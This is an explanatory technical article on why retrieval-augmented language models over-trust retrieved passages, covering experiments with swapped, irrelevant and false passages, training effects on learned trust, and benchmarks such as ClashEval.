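# Why retrieval-augmented language models over-trust retrieved text, and how noise in training counters it

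## How language models use retrieved text

A retrieval-augmented language model is a language model paired with a search system. Before the model answers a question, the search system searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web, and adds the passages that seem most relevant to the model's input. Developers add the search system because a model's training data stops at some date and covers rare subjects thinly, and because users can't trace the model's answers back to sources in that data. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), usually makes answers more accurate but can also make them worse.

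In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, who plays Jason on the American soap opera General Hospital. Given only the question, the model correctly answered Steve Burton. It answered wrongly when the question came after a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. The passage was accurate but irrelevant, since Jason was the actor's name and not the character's. Newer models still have a related problem. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five models tested, including GPT-5.4, often gave up correct answers for false ones in a document.

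### From question to answer

The system has two parts. The retriever searches the collection and returns passages for a question. The reader, a language model, writes the answer from the question and those passages.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave the technique its name, split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and another did the same for the question. The retriever computed the dot product of the two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, then returned the passages with the highest scores. Older retrievers such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the question. Both methods score how well a passage matches the question, so a high-scoring passage may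 not contain an answer. For example, a question about a character named Jason can retrieve a passage about an actor named Jason.

The passages then go into the prompt. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, used a typical layout: first an instruction to extract a short answer from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contains it, then the documents, then the question. From there the reader does what any language model does, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) again and again until the answer is complete. For a question *q* and an answer *y* made up of tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, the probability of the answer without retrieval is

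$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})$$

and with retrieved text *r* it is

$$p(y \mid r, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid r, q, y_{<i})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *y* with the subscript "<i" for the tokens already written. The only difference is *r*. The second formula has no term for how reliable the passage is, so if a bad passage is to count for less than a good one, the weights have to bring that about, and the weights come from training.

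The original design of Lewis and colleagues did include a weighting of sorts. Their reader worked through each of the top *k* passages separately, and the system averaged the results:

$$p(y \mid q) \approx \sum_{r \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(r \mid q) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid r, q, y_{<i})$$

The first factor is the retriever's score converted to a probability, so an answer based on a poorly matching passage gets less weight. This weighting does not protect against a passage that matches well but is wrong. Later systems commonly put all the passages into a single prompt, which removes the weighting.

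In the traditional pipeline, the search happens once, before the model writes anything. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with agentic search, where the model controls when to search, what to search for and how as it works. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models describes a loop in which the model determines when to search, the system runs the search and returns the results, and the cycle can repeat within one request. Agentic search changes which passages the model receives, but they condition the next token in the same way.

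### Two sources for one answer

A reader can therefore draw on both the passage and its stored knowledge, which it acquired in training and holds in its weights. Papers call this stored knowledge "parametric knowledge". A closed-book answer comes from stored knowledge alone, with no passage in the prompt.

There is strong evidence for adding retrieved text to a model's stored knowledge. Lewis and colleagues tested their retrieval system on Natural Questions, a dataset of real queries to Google's search engine. It answered 44.5% of the questions correctly with a reader of only 400 million parameters, compared with 34.5% for a closed-book model of 11 billion parameters. The system still drew on stored knowledge, since it was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

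A model can draw on both sources within a few words. Lewis and colleagues had their model write a quiz clue that mentioned the novel *The Sun Also Rises*. The passage naming the book had a high weight at the word "Sun", and then the weights evened out across passages. Without retrieval, the reader could still complete the title from "The Sun", which suggests that the model used the passage to choose the book and its stored knowledge to finish the title.

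To measure how a passage affects a model's answer, a tester needs to know what the model would have answered without it. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) first asked each model 1,000 questions without passages, labelled the ones it got right as known and the others as unknown, and then added passages. Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the four models in the main experiment, scored 100% on its known questions without passages, by construction. Its score on them fell to 48.8% with ordinary retrieved passages and to 58.4% with passages chosen because they contained the answer. On unknown questions, it scored 14.6% with the answer-containing passages.

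Part of the drop may be plain instability, because the questions were selected for a perfect score, which could only fall when the prompt changed. The models were also small, and Pandey ran them in a compressed form. More importantly, most of the failures did not involve copying. In 61% of the 7B model's failures with answer-bearing passages, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. A passage can cause a wrong answer without the model following it, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself prove too much trust.

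### Three kinds of bad passage

A gold passage contains the correct answer and supports it. Bad passages come in three kinds:

- A random passage is one that the retriever returned for a different question, such as a note on where the Cayman Islands lie, placed before the question about General Hospital.
- A near-miss passage is on the right topic but does not answer the question. Cuconasu and colleagues imagine someone asking for the colour of Napoleon's horse and getting a passage on the colour of his wife Joséphine's. The Gerhardt passage is also a near miss.
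- A false passage answers the question wrongly. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, made one by changing a year, so that a passage on the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dated a division title to 1936 instead of 1995.

A model can reject a random passage by its topic alone. To reject a near miss, which is on topic but doesn't answer the question, it has to compare the passage more closely with the question. A well-made false passage may contain no clue that it is wrong, and then the model can catch the error only by using its stored knowledge or a second passage that contradicts the first.

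The literature has no settled names for these. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) divide them into three groups in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on how confident models should sound when their retrieved passages are unreliable, uses largely the same division.

| Kind of passage | Cuconasu and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | *NOVA* |
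|---|---|---|---|
| Random | random | irrelevant retrieval noise | irrelevant noise |
| Near-miss | distracting | relevant retrieval noise | relevant noise |
| False | no separate category | counterfactual retrieval noise | counterfactual |

Papers use the word "relevant" in different ways. Cuconasu and colleagues call a document relevant if it contains the answer, while Fang and colleagues use "relevant retrieval noise" for a passage that lacks it. Yoran and colleagues use "irrelevant" for both random passages and passages from the bottom of the search results, most of which are probably near misses. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) lists seven types of noise, some of which, such as malformed sentences and questions built on a false premise, have little to do with whether a passage fits its question.

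### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved passage, and correct if it is true. An answer that repeats an error in the passage is therefore faithful but incorrect.

| | Answer follows the passage | Answer departs from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Passage is right | Faithful and correct | Unfaithful and usually wrong: under-trust |
| Passage is wrong | Faithful and wrong: over-trust | Unfaithful, but correct if stored knowledge is right |

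Over-trust means following a passage when ignoring it would have given a better answer. By this definition, the lower left cell is over-trust only where the closed-book answer would have been right; otherwise the false passage has replaced one error with another. Random and near-miss passages fit the table less well because they offer no answer to agree with, but a reader that takes a name from one of them and presents it as the answer is still over-trusting it.

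Under-trust means ignoring a passage that is relevant and correct. Some wrong answers in the upper right cell occur because the model uses the passage but misreads it, and more trust would not fix those. Cuconasu and colleagues give a model a gold passage stating that Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, from Lando Calrissian. When asked who owned the ship before Han Solo, the model answers "Han Solo".

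Reducing a model's over-reliance on stored knowledge can make it over-trust retrieved text. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that earlier methods for making models more faithful to retrieved text made them less rigid in adhering to stored knowledge but more likely to accept flawed passages uncritically. *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), which aims to detect and correct unfaithful answers, notes in its ethics statement that a faithful model can still be misled by its sources.

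Researchers also disagree about what a model should do when a passage contradicts what it memorized. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with a different one and treated the replacement as the right output, because facts change and a model that repeats what it memorized will be out of date. Someone worried about misinformation would mark the same output as a failure. The passage alone may not show whether the model should follow it, since a genuine update and a forgery can read exactly alike.

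### How researchers measure it

Most of the experiments score answers by exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after light normalization. *SQuAD* (2016), a large reading-comprehension dataset, introduced the usual version, which ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the"; Pandey's version also ignores capital letters. The measure is so strict that human readers scored only 77.0% on SQuAD's questions, mostly because they included or left out inessential words, such as "movement of the" before "monsoon trough". Cuconasu and colleagues instead accept any response that contains a reference answer. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, do the same for short factual questions, and if no reference answer appears, they have three language models vote on whether the response means the same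 thing. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly, and changes within one experiment are more informative.

Answer recall measures the retriever's performance as the share of questions for which the retrieved passages contain the correct answer. Chen and colleagues measured 48.5% on Natural Questions with one passage per question and 88.7% with a hundred. Because the measure is based only on matching text, it also counts passages where the right name or year appears in an unrelated sentence.

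The memorization ratio shows which source won when the two conflict. Longpre and colleagues begin with questions that the reader answers correctly from the original passage. One passage states that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They change "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout, ask again whom the United States fought in the First World War, and count the answers:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

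Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the reader still gives the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share on which it gives the swapped one. In one experiment by Longpre and colleagues, the reader gave the original answer 17% of the time and the swapped answer 47% of the time, so the ratio is 17 / (17 + 47), or about 0.27. The ratio leaves out the remaining 36%, where the reader gave some third answer, so the swap can disrupt many answers without the ratio showing it. A low ratio shows that the reader follows the passage. Longpre and colleagues count that as success, but a reader that gave the false answer from every swapped passage would have a ratio of zero.

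### What a robust reader should do

Yoran and colleagues hold that a relevant passage should improve a model's performance and an irrelevant one should not hurt it. On Natural Questions, Llama-2-13B met the first requirement but not the second. It scored 29.6% with no passage, 40.6% with the top search result and 22.0% with a random passage. These requirements don't cover false passages, which are on topic but harmful to follow. In the wider sense, robustness means staying accurate when passages are random, near-miss or false.

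Cao and colleagues measure how well a model meets this standard with the no-degradation rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it. Questions that the model gets wrong both times count in its favour, so a model with little stored knowledge can score well because it has few correct answers that retrieval could spoil. The rate is therefore meaningful only alongside plain accuracy.

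Noise injection means deliberately training a reader on some examples whose passages are random, on topic but unhelpful, or false, so that it learns when to rely on a passage. For example, the RetRobust method of Yoran and colleagues mixes good and bad passages in the training data.

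## Swapped-answer experiments and the learning of trust

Noise injection makes sense only if a reader's trust in passages comes from its training. Two experiments with swapped answers suggest that it does. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that their reader often gave a memorized answer even when the passage contained a different one. A year later Chen and colleagues found that theirs almost never did, and traced the difference to how often the training passages had contained the answer. Both teams used readers that are small by today's standards, but researchers have since tested the same idea on newer models.

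### A reader that kept to its memory

Longpre and colleagues automated the swap that turned Germany into Taiwan. Their software picks out questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. It then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. The results can be odd, as in a passage where the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. Human graders still judged 84% of the swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

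Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the reader, Google's open language model T5, on Natural Questions (trained it further for that one task), with one retrieved passage per question. For the test, they bypassed the retriever and supplied either the gold passage or its swapped version. The memorization ratio was 27.1% on questions whose answers also appear in the training data, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers do not. Most of the knowledge that competed with the passage therefore probably came from the fine-tuning.

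The reader was less likely to repeat a replacement answer of the wrong type. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, the reader still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions it had trained on or whose answers it had seen. It had evidently learned something about what kind of answer a question needs, but that does not protect it from a false passage with a plausible answer.

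Next, Longpre and colleagues varied the quality of the training passages by training copies of the reader on results from further down the search list, which contain the answer less often than the top result. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more the reader relied on memorized answers in the swap test. This held for both a neural retriever and one that matches words. A reader trained on gold passages relied less on memorized answers, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to it always finding the answer in the passage.

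### A reader that copied

Chen and colleagues repeated the swap with readers that take many passages at once. Their main one, Fusion-in-Decoder, is a version of T5 with 770 million parameters. It encodes each passage separately with the question, then draws on all of them as it writes the answer. Chen and colleagues compared versions trained with between 1 and 100 passages per question. With more passages, at least one is more likely to contain the answer. They then swapped the answer in every passage at test time and got these memorization ratios on Natural Questions:

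| Passages per question in training | Answer recall | Ratio with the same number at test | Ratio with one passage at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

As answer recall rose from 48.5% to 88.7%, the memorization ratio fell from about 14% to between 1% and 4%. Most of the drop came with the first few added passages. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the ratio also fell, from 34.8% to 8.5%, as recall rose from 67.1% to 87.9%.

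The reader trained with 100 passages usually copied its answer from them, even when none contained the correct one. On ordinary, unswapped questions, 96.6% of its answers were spans of text from the passages. For 11% of the questions, no passage contained the correct answer, yet the reader still copied a span 82.9% of the time, and was always wrong when it did. When it gave an answer to these questions that wasn't in the passages, it was right 21.3% of the time. Stored knowledge would therefore have corrected some of the copied answers, but perhaps not many, and only those cases count as over-trust.

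By comparison, the original retrieval-augmented reader of Lewis and colleagues copied in 57.9% of such cases. It used five passages, which lacked the answer for 37% of questions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the table because the two readers differ in design as well as in passages.

Chen and colleagues also changed the sentences around the answer. They turned a statement that the Buffalo Bills won their division in 1995 into one that the team did not win it, which removed the support for "1995" without offering another year. The reader still gave the original answer more than 70% of the time, even when every sentence containing it had been negated. This suggests that training taught the reader to find a span of the right type near the right words, and much less to check whether the sentence supported the answer.

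Although the reader mostly copied from the passages, it also used its stored knowledge when they disagreed. When the answer was swapped in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, the reader chose the original 52% of the time and the replacement 25%.

### The odds that training teaches

Training adjusts a reader's weights to make the reference answer more probable. When the passage and the reader's stored knowledge agree, an example gives little indication of which to trust, so the reader learns this mainly from examples where they disagree.

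The following calculation is an illustration and comes from neither paper. Suppose that the passages point to the right answer with probability *r*, that stored knowledge does so with probability *m*, and that the two are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the passages are

$$\frac{r(1-m)}{(1-r)m}$$

The numerator is the chance that the passages are right and stored knowledge is wrong, and the denominator is the chance of the reverse. With a hundred passages, answer recall is *r* = 0.887. If we assume that stored knowledge is right with probability *m* = 0.4, the numerator is 0.887 × 0.6 = 0.532 and the denominator is 0.113 × 0.4 = 0.045, so the odds favor the passages by about 12 to 1. The training data therefore rewards a reader for siding with the passages in nearly every disagreement. With a single passage, where *r* = 0.485, the odds are only 1.4 to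 1, and the reader keeps its memorized answers more often.

The odds are even when *r* equals *m*, so the reader should trust the passages more only when they are right more often than its stored knowledge. If a company deploys the reader on a poor document collection where *r* is 0.3, the top becomes 0.18 and the bottom 0.28, so the reader should prefer its stored knowledge by about 1.6 to 1. But its weights still reflect the old odds of 12 to 1, and unless the passages themselves look unreliable, nothing in the prompt shows that the odds have changed.

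These numbers are rough. Answer recall overstates *r* because it includes chance text matches and because a reader with a hundred passages still has to pick the right span. But both sources tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes the odds more lopsided whenever *r* is above *m*.

There is direct evidence that language models learn odds like these from their training data. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but each time it fails, it becomes more likely that the lock has changed and the player needs a hammer. The scripted player in the training games chose between the tools according to the exact probabilities. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the probability of a change after two failures is 57%, and the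 trained models gave the hammer a probability of 56%.

Some evidence also suggests that a reader's learned trust carries over to new material. Chen and colleagues took the reader trained on Natural Questions with a hundred passages and tested it on TriviaQA, where its memorization ratio was 8.6%. When they trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, the ratio was 5.6%. Retrieval was good on both datasets, however, so these tests do not show what happens when the passages get worse.

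### Is passage quality the cause?

The table from Chen and colleagues shows a correlation, but the number of training passages rose along with answer recall, and a reader might copy more simply because it has seen more text. The last column shows that the ratio stays low with a single passage at test time, which rules out the number of test passages as the explanation but not the number of training passages. Longpre and colleagues held the number of training passages at one and still found that worse passages led to more memorized answers. Together, the two experiments make a good case that passage quality matters, although lower-ranked passages differ from top results in more than whether they contain the answer.

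A cleaner test requires control over everything a model reads. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people. Each document described three people twice, in different words, so the model could predict much of the second description by copying from the first. The text was clean, meaning that the two descriptions always agreed and copying never failed. When the researchers later gave the model a context that contradicted what it had memorized, it consistently followed the context, even for facts it could otherwise predict with high confidence.

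Kim and colleagues then replaced 1% of the facts in the first descriptions with random alternatives. The model still preferred the context early in training, but it relied more on its stored knowledge as its memory improved. This matches the odds calculation, since copying was now right 99% of the time and stored knowledge became more reliable once its accuracy passed that level. They give much the same explanation, describing the noise as a ceiling on how reliable copying can be.

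The noise had a harmful effect that the calculation does not predict. By the end of training, the model could answer only 31.5% of questions about people it had never seen, although the context contained the answers. With 10% noise, it could answer only 14.1%. The model had no stored knowledge of these people, so it should still have followed the context. Kim and colleagues suggest that it partly lost the ability to use context because it seldom needed to. When they made some people common in the training text and most people rare, accuracy on unseen people at 1% noise rose to 84.0%. The model then tended to answer from memory about the common people and from the context about the rare ones.

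In a further test, researchers trained existing models for another 500 steps on biographies of 1,000 people. Models that had learned from noisy text relied more on context after extra training on clean text. Models that had learned from clean text relied more on memory after extra training on noisy text, particularly for facts they were confident about. Brief extra training can therefore change how much a model relies on context, at least in small models with invented facts.

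A larger model stores more correct answers, which raises *m* and lowers the odds for the passage. Longpre and colleagues compared T5 readers with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the memorization ratio rose with size from under 15% to 50% or more on training questions and familiar ones. A difference in *m* might also explain why the TriviaQA reader with one passage relied on its memory more than the Natural Questions reader did, even though its passages were better. Chen and colleagues warn that their finding will not hold for models that store much more knowledge, or where retrieval is much worse.

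On this account, larger models should over-trust less unless their training passages improve too. Kim and colleagues found such a trend when they tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. By the end of general training, the larger models preferred stored knowledge more strongly. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a study of how models respond to stated beliefs, also reports that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models follow contradictory context less than smaller ones do.

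### Altered passages that raise trust

Longpre and colleagues regarded reliance on memory as the fault to fix. They replaced the answer in training passages with a different one and made the replacement the target answer. A reader trained on the Taiwan passage, for example, had to answer "Taiwan". These examples added 25% to the training set. Whenever a memorized original answer conflicted with the passage in one of them, the passage was right by construction.

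The memorization ratio on familiar questions fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered passages also improved, from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles that the reader had not trained on. But the test passages were all gold, so trusting them more was unlikely to lower accuracy. With random or false passages, the same training might well have lowered it.

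*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) still uses this method to make answers more faithful to retrieved text. It adds false passages to the training data so that a model relies more on retrieved text and less on what it has memorized. Training on a false passage thus raises trust in retrieved text when the target answer agrees with the passage, and should lower that trust when the target is the true answer.

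### What instruction tuning does to newer models

Few current reader models learn to use retrieved passages by training on a single question-answering dataset. Most get much of their behaviour from instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. Some of these examples include a source document, but many do not. Whether instruction tuning teaches the same reliance on retrieved text depends on the examples.

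Fine-tuning on examples with helpful documents teaches a model to trust retrieved text. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight short documents. In one version all eight supported the correct answer, and in another they all came from unrelated fields. The models then answered new questions with supporting documents, misleading documents or none.

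Training on helpful documents instead of unrelated ones widened the gap between a model's accuracy with supporting documents and its accuracy with misleading ones, by 42.8 percentage points for the smallest model and 18.0 for the largest. Closed-book accuracy fell by 1.7 to 6.3 points, though the smallest of these drops could be due to chance. The wider gap is close to the gold-passage result of Longpre and colleagues, in models several years newer.

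Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found a similar trade-off with more ordinary instruction data. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 29,000 examples, either with or without relevant passages. On a test that asks for the answer given in an altered passage, the models tuned with passages scored between 71% and 75%, and the others between 54% and 61%. When questions came without a passage, the models tuned without passages did better. The researchers got better results by using two models, one for questions with a passage and one for questions without, than by training a single model on a mixture.

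General instruction datasets give less consistent results. Kim and colleagues tested two open models before and after tuning on one such dataset, Tulu. Pythia-6.9B followed a contradicting context 5% of the time before tuning and 78% after. For OLMo-7B the figure rose from 39% to 72%.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, also used Tulu and Pythia, among other datasets and models, and found that reliance on context rose early in tuning and then fell. The two results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues measured reliance only at the start and end of tuning, and a model can finish below its peak but above where it began.

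Goyal and colleagues, in a workshop version of the paper (2025), attribute the decline to examples whose context repeats what the model already knows, so that it can produce the target answer without reading the context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a related problem. Instructions that depend on earlier text are rare in the three datasets it examines, and it proposes that models learn to give the user's text less weight as a result. Both findings fit the account of learned trust, in which a model comes to rely on passages to the extent that its training answers depend on them.

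The way a false claim is presented also affects whether a model follows it. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small models before and after instruction tuning. The models saw a false claim either in one bare sentence, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, or in a short passage that added supporting detail about a career in the NBA, the American basketball league. The table gives the share of cases in which each model followed the false claim.

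| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after | Short passage, before | Short passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to the bare sentence but barely changed their response to the passage. Retrievers usually return passages, so the added resistance offers little protection in practice. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* also found that most tuned models follow contradictory context no more than their untuned versions do, though Qwen3-8B is an exception.

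A well-calibrated reader would give a passage less weight when it has high confidence in its own answer. If stored knowledge is right 99% of the time on some question and the passages 88.7% of the time, the odds favour stored knowledge by about 13 to 1 when the two disagree. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models showed almost no such adjustment. They followed a single contradicting passage 97% to 100% of the time when their confidence in a fact was low and 94% to 99% of the time when it was high. The model that Kim and colleagues trained on clean text also followed the context at every level of confidence. Training on similarly reliable text could explain the four models' behaviour, but the experiment did not examine their training data.

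### What reinforcement learning might do

Many developers follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers can correct misplaced trust, but only if the model already departs from that habit often enough.

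Before reinforcement learning, the models split their choices between the key and the hammer in proportion to the odds in the training games. Afterwards, they favored the better choice more strongly. When one failure was not enough reason to switch from the key, the hammer's share fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when the hammer had become the better choice, its share rose from 56% to 77%. The models did not simply come to favor the key more, even though most of the rewarded games had involved it.

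But when the training games showed the switch to the hammer in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch. The models tried the hammer too rarely for the reward to strengthen it, and training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. A reader that almost always copies retrieved text could have the same problem, because it would rarely produce a correct answer from stored knowledge for a reward to reinforce. This is only a prediction for readers, since the puzzles involve no retrieved text.

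With four to eight times as much training on the puzzles, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before. Learning it depended on the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. For a model that reads retrieved passages, the equivalent would be questions on which the passage is bad, stored knowledge is right, and at least one attempt ignores the passage. A training set made up almost entirely of good passages contains few such questions.

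## Tests with false and irrelevant passages

Training can teach a reader to over-trust its passages, but experiments on small readers do not show how often widely used models do this. To measure this, researchers have altered passages by known amounts and checked whether the models' answers changed too.

### ClashEval: false answers by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected about 1,300 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the right answer. Every model answered first without a passage, then with the correct one, then with versions that made the answer wrong by a chosen amount. For doses, records and news figures, the researchers multiplied the true value by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names and cities to three degrees, so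 that "Bob Green" could become the ordinary "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the absurd "Blob Lawnface".

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a retrieved passage and changed its answer to the correct 30 mg when the passage gave that figure. It also changed its answer to 45 mg when the passage gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg.

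The test covers conflicts where only the model's closed-book answer was right and conflicts where only the passage was right, because a model could reject every false passage by ignoring all passages. The table gives the six models' results, with the first kind of conflict in the first three columns of figures and the second kind in the last.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Took the false value | Gave neither | Took the correct value from the passage |
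|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's best-known finding states this of models in general. Claude Opus took the false value about half as often and accepted corrections as readily as GPT-4o, so a model can resist false passages without rejecting good ones. Llama-3 took fewer false values than GPT-4o but lost more of its correct answers, because it often gave an answer that matched neither the passage nor its original answer.

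Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from their own answer. This gives some protection against absurd errors but much less against a dose that is wrong by half, which a user is also less likely to notice. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus adopted false values 30% less often than GPT-4o.

Models were also less likely to follow a passage when they were more confident in their own answer, but the size of this effect varied. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the answer it produced without the passage. They fitted a line relating this confidence to the share of cases in which the model followed the passage, and the slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject and model. A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% therefore lowers the chance of following the passage by 8 percentage points at the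 shallowest slope and 36 at the steepest.

The researchers also tried a correction outside the model. They ranked each closed-book answer by its probability among all the closed-book answers, ranked each answer given with a passage among the others given with a passage, and kept whichever of the two answers to a question ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It took false values about a third as often as before, but it rejected correct passages in 8.5% of all cases instead of 2.1%. The probabilities evidently contained information about which source to trust that GPT-4o did not use when it answered.

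### The same question for newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, and their results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, which found that most models almost always follow a single contradicting sentence, also varied what surrounded that sentence. In one version, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In another, run on 100 of the 450 questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

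| Model | False sentence, then question | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

These figures include questions that the models could not answer correctly on their own. A fourth version of the prompt quoted the model's closed-book answer back to it and then stated the false one. The results for this version are split by whether the closed-book answer was right, which allows a closer comparison with ClashEval. GPT-5.5 gave up correct answers 98.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 93.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 56.6%.

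GPT-5.5 did much worse than GPT-4o had two years earlier, but the two tests differed. ClashEval presented its text as retrieved context, whereas this test put a bare assertion directly before the question, which a model might reasonably take as something the user wants it to assume. The last column of the table supports this reading, since the three closed models could nearly always ignore the false sentence when told to. They seem to defer to it by default rather than because they are unable to reject it. The study did not test how the same instruction affects answers when the document is right.

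In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) did measure that drawback for a more elaborate prompt. They took 2,250 questions from three existing datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter the passages by swapping names, shifting dates, adding contradictions or adding distracting evidence. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% on the original passages and 63.0% on the altered ones. Three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, scored between 76.0% and 79.4% on the altered passages. They may have scored higher than Gemini partly because passages altered by Gemini may mislead Gemini most.

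Telling Gemini to override the passage when it conflicted with established facts raised its score on altered passages from 63.0% to 73.5%. A five-step procedure, in which the model wrote out the passage's answer and its own before choosing, raised the score to 78.1% but lowered accuracy on the original passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. Oddly, the model then did better on altered passages than on original ones. The researchers suggest that many alterations left enough in the rest of the text to recover the right answer.

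In a harsher test, Chen, Qian and colleagues took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception as the passage, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Gemini scored 15.0%. The researchers did not run these questions without a passage, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers the passages caused.

### Scoring how distracting a passage is

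A false passage states a wrong answer outright. A near miss does not, yet a reader may still take an answer from it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score this risk for each passage separately. They give a model one question *q* and one passage *p* that does not contain the answer, and tell it to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE". The score is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

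$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

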